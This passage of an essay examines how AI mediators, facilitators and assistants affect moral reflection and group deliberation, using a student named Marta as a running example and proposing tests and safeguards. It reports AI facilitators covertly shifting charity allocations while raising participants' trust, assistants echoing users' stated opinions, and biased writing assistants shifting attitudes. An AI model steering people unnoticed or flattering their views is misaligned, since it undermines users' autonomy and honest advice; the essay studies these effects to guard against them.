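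Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

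The system was not built to find out who was right, and it doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 representative participants, the share who wanted an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts, but this doesn't show that the new opinions were better.

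### Minority views and the accuracy of summaries

On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion, and 0.36 in the revised statements, so dissenters gained influence over the wording. Yet participants' own positions tended to move towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, and the minority in only 20–26%.

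Ordinary language models seem to represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 benchmark paper, tested 18 of them on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions, and their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A small model trained on human judgments scored the summaries. Its scores matched human ratings better than those of larger general-purpose models did, but the correlation was only about 0.48, so the results are a rough guide.

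The critiques may explain much of the difference. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minority opinions received extra weight only after participants had objected to a draft, which they can't do when a summary is final.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) also warn that the system may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. Because the system's internal election uses these predictions, these people's interests could suffer even if every predicted vote counts equally. The researchers propose showing participants the predictions made about them and letting them correct mistakes, which would give them more control.

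They also worry that a statement acceptable to a thousand people might be too bland to be useful. Marta's family could unanimously endorse "We care about animals and about our heritage" and be no nearer to deciding about the farm. They suggest dividing the thousand people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. However, small distortions could build up. If each of the three rounds of summarising reduced a minority view's weight by a fifth, a view held by 30% of people would count for only about 15% in the final statement.

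A more basic objection is that a mediator shouldn't aim at agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as participants in a discussion. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues' 2024 paper offers a partial answer, which is that people may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without giving up their own views. This defends only statements that record the disagreement, and a system scored on approval has some incentive to leave it out.

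### AI facilitators in live discussions

Other systems join the conversation as it happens. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested one in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Members of a group mostly discuss what they all already know, a familiar weakness that the experiment was designed to test. It asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In some groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early favourites. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without.

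This is encouraging, but some of the gain may have come from agreement rather than insight. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Groups with a facilitator still left most of their members' private information unused. Of the six private facts about the best candidate held by each group's members, groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. The researchers had also built a correct answer into the task.

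In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to moral reflection, asking 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having a facilitator. Their main reason was that facilitated discussions felt more inclusive, though neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

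The facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this steering occurred. The analysis of steering was exploratory, so it needs repeating, and the discussions lasted only five minutes. Still, the result suggests that a group can't detect steering by asking its members whether the discussion felt fair.

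Even with a good mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save Marta time and might work well for bargaining between views that people already hold, but it is much less suitable for reflection. As Enríquez and colleagues argue, people gain empathy and revise their preferences by taking part. If a representative heard the best argument against Marta's view and she didn't, she would have no reason of her own to change her mind.

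### Two proposals for all of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for an extremely powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those improved wishes agree. He wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about.

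The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection" carried out by actual people. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then spend perhaps many centuries working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Unlike people living under Yudkowsky's system, those who lived through a long reflection could follow the arguments behind its conclusions. But they would also be exposed to the ordinary failures of human discussion.

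**Who sets the terms.** Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them, and how much agreement is enough. A long reflection would need people to run it, and Marta's family shows how much power the person who sets the agenda can have. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive, not just the programmers and their friends, and extrapolate their wishes as they themselves would want. This limits the programmers' power to impose their own values, but it has the circularity problem Carlsmith describes, because the programmers still need a procedure for finding out how people would want their wishes extrapolated.

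Combining people's views could still be a problem even if they were better informed. Ideal versions of Marta's three relatives could be split exactly as the real ones are. Yudkowsky's requirement of broad agreement can prevent contradictions, as the stricter voting rule did, but it would leave many questions open. Pigs would also have no say. A defender can answer that the result would protect pigs if well-informed people would care about them, but the pigs' fate would then depend on that prediction being right.

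**Loss of diversity.** A discussion that includes all of humanity has no outsiders to point out what everyone has missed. After a few centuries of talking to each other, people might agree for the same reasons the residents of Boulder did. Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up farther together" could also produce some of the agreement that the system is supposed to discover.

Yudkowsky can reply that the system would not impose a single answer where people's improved wishes still differed. MacAskill responds by favouring a "morally exploratory" world, in which different societies try out different ways of living and learn from one another. Suppose each society has a 30% chance of going badly wrong. If humanity reflects as one society, that is the chance that everyone goes wrong. If five societies reflect independently, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. This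 is a strong argument for keeping them apart for a while, but real societies copy each other, and a society that got things right would still have to persuade the rest. Views may spread because they are the most appealing or have the most military force behind them, rather than because they are right.

**Enforced delay.** A long reflection works only if nobody acts before it ends. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that holding everyone back would require something like a world government, which could stifle change and decay over time. Such a government might also impose its own values, which is what the reflection was meant to prevent. MacAskill calls a version of this difficulty the lock-in paradox. People might have to commit to some institutions now to keep humanity from committing itself too early.

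Ord replies that ordinary life would continue. People would go on pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice, and they could close factory farms without waiting for a complete theory of value. Only choices that close off humanity's options would have to wait. He also estimates that the part of the universe humanity could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would put only about 0.0002% of it out of reach.

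This is a good answer to the complaint that delay wastes opportunities, at least for someone who measures opportunities by the size of the reachable universe. It is a weaker answer to Hanson. Enforcing a ban on a short list of irreversible actions would take less power than enforcing a ban on change in general, but the enforcers would still have to stop anyone, anywhere, who was determined to break the ban. They would also have to decide what belongs on the list before the reflection through which they were supposed to learn what matters.

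## Designing a procedure that guards against these failures

A careful procedure can make bad influences easier to notice and mistakes easier to correct, though no procedure can guarantee a good moral conclusion. Marta can test a procedure before she relies on it and follow a few rules while she uses it. Every precaution has a drawback, and most make some other failure more likely.

### Tests to run first

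Invariance tests are easiest to run on an AI assistant, because Marta can start a fresh conversation each time. She can change the order of the considerations, the wording, the opinion she states at the start, or the assistant itself. None of these bears on whether she should eat pork, so the advice should stay the same. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that fails such a test to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The inconsistency is enough to show that something went wrong, even without reading the model's reasoning. They also cite research in which superficial format changes reversed up to 98% of a model's judgments.

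An assistant that answered "give up pork" to every question would pass all of these tests. So Marta also needs to change something that matters, for instance by supposing that the pigs live outdoors and rarely suffer, and check that the advice changes. In the everyday dilemmas that Tennant and colleagues used, a relevant new consideration moved the models' verdicts by up to 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, though it moved Claude's by at most 0.40.

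Another test is to hear the opposite case from an equally skilled advocate. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Participants first judged two trolley dilemmas. The researchers had prepared two ChatGPT counterarguments for each dilemma, so they could show each participant a case against the judgment that person had just made. Afterwards, they explained to participants that the AI had not found anyone's judgment incorrect.

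Marta could ask for the best case against each answer, of the same length and under the same rule against false claims. If both cases persuade her about equally, she has learned little except that the assistant argues well. If only one persuades her, that is some evidence for its conclusion, provided the other side was argued properly. She can check this by asking someone who eats meat with a clear conscience whether the defence of eating meat is the one he would give. The drawback is that a skilful argument can make a weak position look respectable.

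She can also try the procedure on a question whose answer hardly anyone now disputes. For example, she could give an assistant the opinions of a typical white South Carolinian in 1837, along with Calhoun's arguments for slavery and the abolitionists' replies, and see whether the procedure leads it to favour abolition. It would be alarming if it didn't, but success would mean less, because the assistant's training text includes nearly two centuries of later writing about slavery, and it may be repeating the answer instead of working it out.

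Her test questions should also include reforms that turned out to be terrible, such as the compulsory sterilisation that many educated people supported in the early twentieth century. If she uses only abolition and votes for women, a procedure that favours every bold reform will get full marks.

### Twelve runs of one question

Suppose Marta wants to know whether an assistant's advice about factory-farmed pork depends on how she approaches the subject. In each conversation, she tells it three things: Rachels's argument, a defence of meat-eating, and what the film shows. She tries each of the six possible orders twice, once after saying she leans towards giving up pork and once after saying she leans towards continuing to eat it, which makes twelve conversations.

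She sends the three items in separate messages, because the models that Tennant and colleagues tested were reliably sensitive to order only then. (When she wants advice instead of a test, she should put everything in one message for the same reason.)

The table shows three results she might get. In each cell, the first verdict comes from the run in which she leaned towards giving up pork, and the second from the run in which she leaned towards continuing to eat it.

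| Order | Agreement | Split by order | Split by start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachels, defender, film | stop, stop | stop, stop | stop, eat |
| Rachels, film, defender | stop, stop | stop, stop | stop, eat |
| Film, Rachels, defender | stop, stop | stop, stop | stop, eat |
| Defender, Rachels, film | stop, stop | eat, eat | stop, eat |
| Defender, film, Rachels | stop, stop | eat, eat | stop, eat |
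| Film, defender, Rachels | stop, stop | eat, eat | stop, eat |

If all twelve runs agree, neither the order nor her stated opinion made a difference. If the verdicts split by order, each one matched whichever article came first, and she shouldn't rely on either unless she has a reason to put one article first. If they split by the opinion stated at the start, the assistant has only repeated her own opinion to her.

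If twelve classmates' conclusions split according to their starting views, flattery would be a less likely explanation. It's more likely that their starting convictions decided the matter and the reading changed nobody's mind. According to *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, runs that end differently suggest that something about the way the person reflects is unreliable. They may also show that her values are under-defined. She can look for a mistake in the runs first, and take the possibility of under-defined values more seriously if she can't find one.

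Actual results will be less tidy. If the assistant chose each verdict by coin toss, at least nine of the twelve would agree about 15% of the time, and at least ten would agree about 4% of the time, so nine out of twelve is weak evidence of stability. Marta should also repeat one of the runs several times without changing anything, to see how much the verdict varies on its own.

Even twelve identical verdicts could be wrong. Ivor might endorse random killing whatever order he read the arguments in, and most planters in Calhoun's state would have reached the same verdict on slavery from either starting point they took seriously.

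Another weakness of using a single model is that all its runs share its biases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is so biased against meat that its verdict would be "stop" in every run regardless, and that otherwise its verdict is always correct. Marta is then certain to see twelve verdicts of "stop" if giving up pork is right, and has a 20% chance of seeing them if it is wrong. Seeing all twelve should raise her confidence that giving up pork is right from 50% to 83%. A thousand more runs would leave it at 83%, because they would share any bias the model has.

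A second model with an independent 20% chance of leaning that way would raise her confidence to 96% if it agreed. But models from different companies may not be independent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal values in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Twelve people with different upbringings would be a better check, though it would take much longer to organise.

### Rules for one person

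Tests tell Marta something about her tools. She also needs rules for her own part in the process.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a view and reasons before opening the assistant | Unnoticed influence, rationalization | About a quarter of an hour | Committing too early |
| Let the assistant ask questions before it argues | Taking over its verdict, sycophancy | Slower, and some facts may never come up | Rationalization, if nothing challenges her excuses |
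| Spread the sessions over several days | Deciding during a temporary shift | Delay | Deferring without end |
| Consult people and sources outside the system | Biases that all the runs share | Time and some privacy | Polarization, if everyone she asks thinks alike |
| Compare the result with the first record | Value drift | Very little | Clinging to a bad starting view |
| Make the first commitment reversible | Committing too early | The benefits of a firm decision | Drifting back into old habits |

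Recording her first view protects Marta less than one might hope. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answers in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% of the trials where it agreed.

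Practising alone first doesn't seem to help much either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by which of two colours covered more area, with and without help from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. People who worked alone first misclassified 7% of those samples, then 37% once the AI began helping. Those who started with the AI also misclassified 37%, and still misclassified 33% after the help ended. About 81% of the participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

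Both tasks involve pictures, and people may defend a moral conviction more firmly than an opinion about coloured cells. But the participants could see the correct answer on the screen, and Marta can't. So the record is mainly useful for detecting change, because without it she couldn't say on Friday how much her view had changed since Monday.

Marta should write the note without the assistant's help. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. The writers seemed more opinionated to readers when they had used AI. They objected to many of the ways AI distorted how they came across, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the distortions. A note written with AI might therefore record a stronger view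 than Marta held. As the poster study suggests, the note should begin with her first reaction, before any reasons. It should also say how sure she is.

**Questions before arguments.** In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people considered whether to sacrifice one life to save five after reading advice for or against it. The advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument. If Marta starts by asking for a verdict, she may adopt it and pay little attention to the reasons.

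Asking questions delays the verdict, but questions can also steer a person toward one. The persuasive chatbot that Teng and colleagues used had instructions to raise serious ethical considerations "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user". Marta can reduce this problem by asking for questions that people on each side would want her to answer, and then choosing some from each side.

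**Time between sessions.** In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift towards personal values had almost disappeared by the end of the next task, so even sleeping on a decision may help. Some influences last longer. The people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistakes straight afterwards, and waiting won't correct a false belief that Marta never checks. After a break, she should reread her first note and start a new conversation, because the old one still contains the earlier framing.

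There is little direct evidence that talking to other people undoes an AI system's influence. The main argument for doing so is that other people are likely to make different mistakes from the AI system. This works only if Marta chooses them with that in mind. Three friends from her vegetarian society would make her more confident without protecting her much, whereas a pig farmer, a vet and her grandmother would probably each notice something different. To check factual claims, she can read an inspection report herself instead of the assistant's summary.

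If Marta's final view differs from her first, she should name the reason that changed it and check that the reason is true. If she can't name one, she can act on the new view in a way she can undo, then return to the question later. If her view hasn't changed, she should be equally curious about why, because reflection barely tests a view that no evidence could have changed.

### Socratic and co-reasoning assistants

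Some philosophers have proposed a Socratic AI, an assistant that promotes no moral theory and helps people examine their own views. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that it could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. He prefers a personalised advisor that openly works from the user's values.

Lang's advisor would use interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of the user's behaviour to build one model of her as she is and another of the person she would like to be. When she asks for advice, it suggests whatever seems most likely to narrow the gap between the two. In his example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If she wants to be a strict vegetarian, the advisor will remind her of that.

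The difficulty comes when the user replies that she doesn't want to be that person. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" by holding her to the values she started with, but this may block a real change of mind. Or it can "chase the horizon" by accepting whatever she now says she values, but then it will go along with every excuse.

Suppose Marta, three years after her course, tells the advisor that she no longer minds eating bacon. Lang distinguishes three explanations:

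- The advisor misunderstood what she valued in the first place.
- Her values have changed.
- She still holds the old value, but denies it because living by it is hard.

If she says she never cared about pigs, this points to a misunderstanding. If she says she no longer cares, it could be a real change or an excuse, and the two can sound identical.

Lang's answer is co-reasoning, a continuing exchange in which the advisor and the user must both give reasons. The advisor might ask what Marta was thinking when she first ate bacon again, or whether she has ever lived up to a demand that seemed too heavy at first. By default, it supports the view she endorsed after deliberating, and it expects a fuller explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. She only has to show that her values have changed, not that the new ones are right. If the matter stays unclear, the advisor leaves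 its models as they are until it learns more. It may refuse to update them, but it can't overrule her decision.

This is a promising response to sycophancy, but so far it is only a philosophical proposal, and Lang reports no experiment. The rule about abrupt changes would miss gradual drift unless the advisor compared Marta with her original record as well as with last week's model. The signs the advisor looks for can also mislead. Lang treats the feeling of having betrayed one's principles as evidence of weak will, but he admits that Huck Finn felt this when protecting Jim.

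Lang also considers the objection that the advisor might help someone with repugnant values live by them more effectively. He replies that bad values are less likely to survive close examination, and that developers could exclude the worst ones. But Ivor's reflection only entrenched his belief in random killing, which is a reason to doubt the first reply.

A user might also believe whatever the advisor tells her about herself, and then grow to fit the description. Lang suggests that, by default, the advisor keep to plain text and make factual claims with as little slant as possible. Another worry is that the user would hear only her own values. Lang expects the advisor to encourage many users to talk to other people, but concedes that someone who admires total self-reliance might end up more isolated.

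Marta doesn't have to wait for such a system. She can paste her first note into an ordinary assistant and ask it to question her about every difference between that note and what she says now. It is safer for her to keep the note herself, so that no system can change it before using it as the standard.

### Warnings and disclosure

A much easier safeguard is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or that the AI may be biased. The evidence that this works is mixed and depends on the warning's content.

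Labels saying who wrote a message seem to do little on their own to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed results. In one experiment, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than a human. In another, the label made hardly any difference when the messages suited the reader's personality.

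Warnings about bias can fail too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested slanted sentence completions. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Explaining the bias to participants beforehand or afterwards made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, said this surprised the researchers because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation.

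Other warnings have partly worked. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same kind of tissue-sample task. They told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time. People who were told the error rate followed fewer bad recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last of the three experiments, people who received AI advice with a warning still made more mistakes than people who received no AI advice.

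*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, it fell by only 0.86 points, or 28% less. A message that mentioned bias without giving a direction reduced persuasion significantly less than the party-specific warning did.

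This warning made people resist a chatbot that had been instructed to be truthful and was defending the consensus among economists. People who received it wrote and argued more, and kept more of their misconceptions. A warning that weakens good and bad arguments alike helps only if the assistant is more likely to mislead people than to correct them.

Marta would gain more from a warning she can act on. If she reads "This assistant works for the buyer" rather than "AI can make mistakes," she knows to check whether the assistant has left out reasons against selling the farm.

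### Rules for groups

Groups need some additional safeguards, because their members influence one another and someone has to run the discussion.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced material | A skewed pool of arguments | Someone has to write it | False balance between a good view and a bad one |
| Private judgments before discussion | Conformity, unnoticed steering | A little time | Digging in |
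| A varied agenda | Results that depend on the order of votes | Extra votes | Deadlock |
| Recorded dissent | False agreement, lost minority views | A less clear result | Undue weight for a bad minority view |
| Shared control of the AI mediator's instructions | Hidden steering | Time, and some understanding of the system | Majority control, if most members can outvote the rest on the wording |

The best evidence for **balanced material** comes from deliberative polls, although nobody has separated the effect of the briefing from the effect of mixing people with different views. In Marta's family, each side could write its own reasons and check the other's for errors. That prevents a one-sided list, but it doesn't show whether both sides deserve equal space.

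**Private judgments** made the steering visible in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. Each person divided the money privately before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure the change. Like Marta's note, the record doesn't prevent the influence. Keeping the first judgments anonymous may also be wise, because someone who has announced a position may feel obliged to defend it.

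In List's model, the order of the votes can decide the outcome, which is a reason to **vary the agenda**. Marta, her brother and her aunt could vote privately on all three of their questions about the farm at once. If the majorities conflict, everyone will see it, and the family can discuss which answer to give up. They may not agree on one, but the person who wrote the agenda won't have decided for them.

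**Recording dissent** works best when it can still change the result. Tessler and colleagues report that the statements the Habermas Machine produced after members had criticised a draft received more approval, even after accounting for the extra effort members had put in. Dissent is harder when one member has power over the others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two remedies, one in which the AI writes its own counterarguments and one in which people in the minority pass their objections to the group through the AI. Neither would do much to hide who objected in a family of three, where everybody can guess.

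An AI that plays devil's advocate, as in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), may also be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found that real differences of opinion did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice.

**Instructions to an AI mediator** deserve as much attention as the choice of a human chair. In their first study, Parisi and colleagues gave the AI facilitators a short prompt like one an ordinary organiser might write. It set the goal of helping the group reach consensus and left the method open. Marta's family may not want consensus. They could instead ask the mediator to summarise each person's reasons, point out what nobody has discussed, and make no recommendations. All three should see the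 wording and agree to any change.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested a facilitator with a similar restriction. The researchers wanted members to feel that the decision was their own. They note that the facilitator's messages took time to read and may have made people feel rushed. The restriction may also lead the group to miss a trade-off that a more active mediator would have pointed out. A mediator that recommends nothing can still steer the group, as the thinking partners did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The family could check for steering by discussing a similar question without the mediator, or by giving it different instructions and seeing whether the outcome changes.

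### When safeguards conflict

Nobody has tested all these safeguards together, and some of them conflict. Questions protect people who are easily swayed, but someone attached to a convenient answer needs to hear an argument against it. For example, Scott Alexander, who found every theory convincing in turn, should begin with questions and long breaks, while Dana, who wants to keep the $20, should begin with the case for giving it back.

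A test can be too strict. If each run of a procedure has a 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion, independently of the others, all twelve runs will reach it only about 28% of the time. If Marta insisted on unanimity, she would usually reject a correct conclusion and go on deliberating. The conclusions she rejected would often be surprising ones, because runs are less likely to reach an unfamiliar answer than a familiar one.

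A short note is enough for an ordinary lunch. Before selling the farm, she should do much more, starting by considering the opposite case and consulting people with no connection to the buyer.

### Marta's week again

On Monday, before she reads anything, Marta writes half a page by hand. She is about 70% sure there is nothing wrong with eating pork. Her main reason is that everyone she loves eats it, and she admits she would hate to give up Sunday lunch. She adds that she would change her mind if most farmed pigs turned out to suffer badly.

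Marta reads Rachels and a defender of meat-eating on the same afternoon, tossing a coin to decide which to read first. A classmate reads them in the opposite order. On Tuesday Marta watches the film, then looks up how common the conditions it shows are. Before the discussion, each student writes an answer on an unsigned card. Marta asks her teaching assistant for the best objection to his vegetarianism.

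On Wednesday an AI assistant questions her without giving its opinion. It asks what the Sunday meal means to her grandmother, which she had left out of her note. The next day, in new conversations, she asks for the strongest case against each answer and then does the twelve runs on two questions. Suppose eleven of the twelve runs advise her to stop eating factory-farmed pork, but their advice on whether she may eat a pig that lived well and died painlessly depends entirely on which opinion she stated at the start.

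By Friday she is about 80% sure that eating factory-farmed pork is wrong. Comparing this with her note, she can see that she changed her mind because the conditions in the film turned out to be common and the defender's article gave no good excuse for them. Her classmate, who read the articles in the other order, agrees. She can't tell whether her view would have changed as much if her teaching assistant had eaten meat, so she lowers her confidence to 75%. The eleven verdicts add only a little support, since they all came from one model.

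The assistant hasn't helped Marta resolve the question of painless killing, and she leaves it open. She gives up factory-farmed pork for two months and puts a date in her diary to reconsider. Her grandmother agrees to buy the Sunday joint from a neighbour who keeps his pigs outdoors, and Marta goes to see the pigs. If she is eating bacon most weekends three years later, she can check Friday's note to see whether any of the reasons in it has changed.
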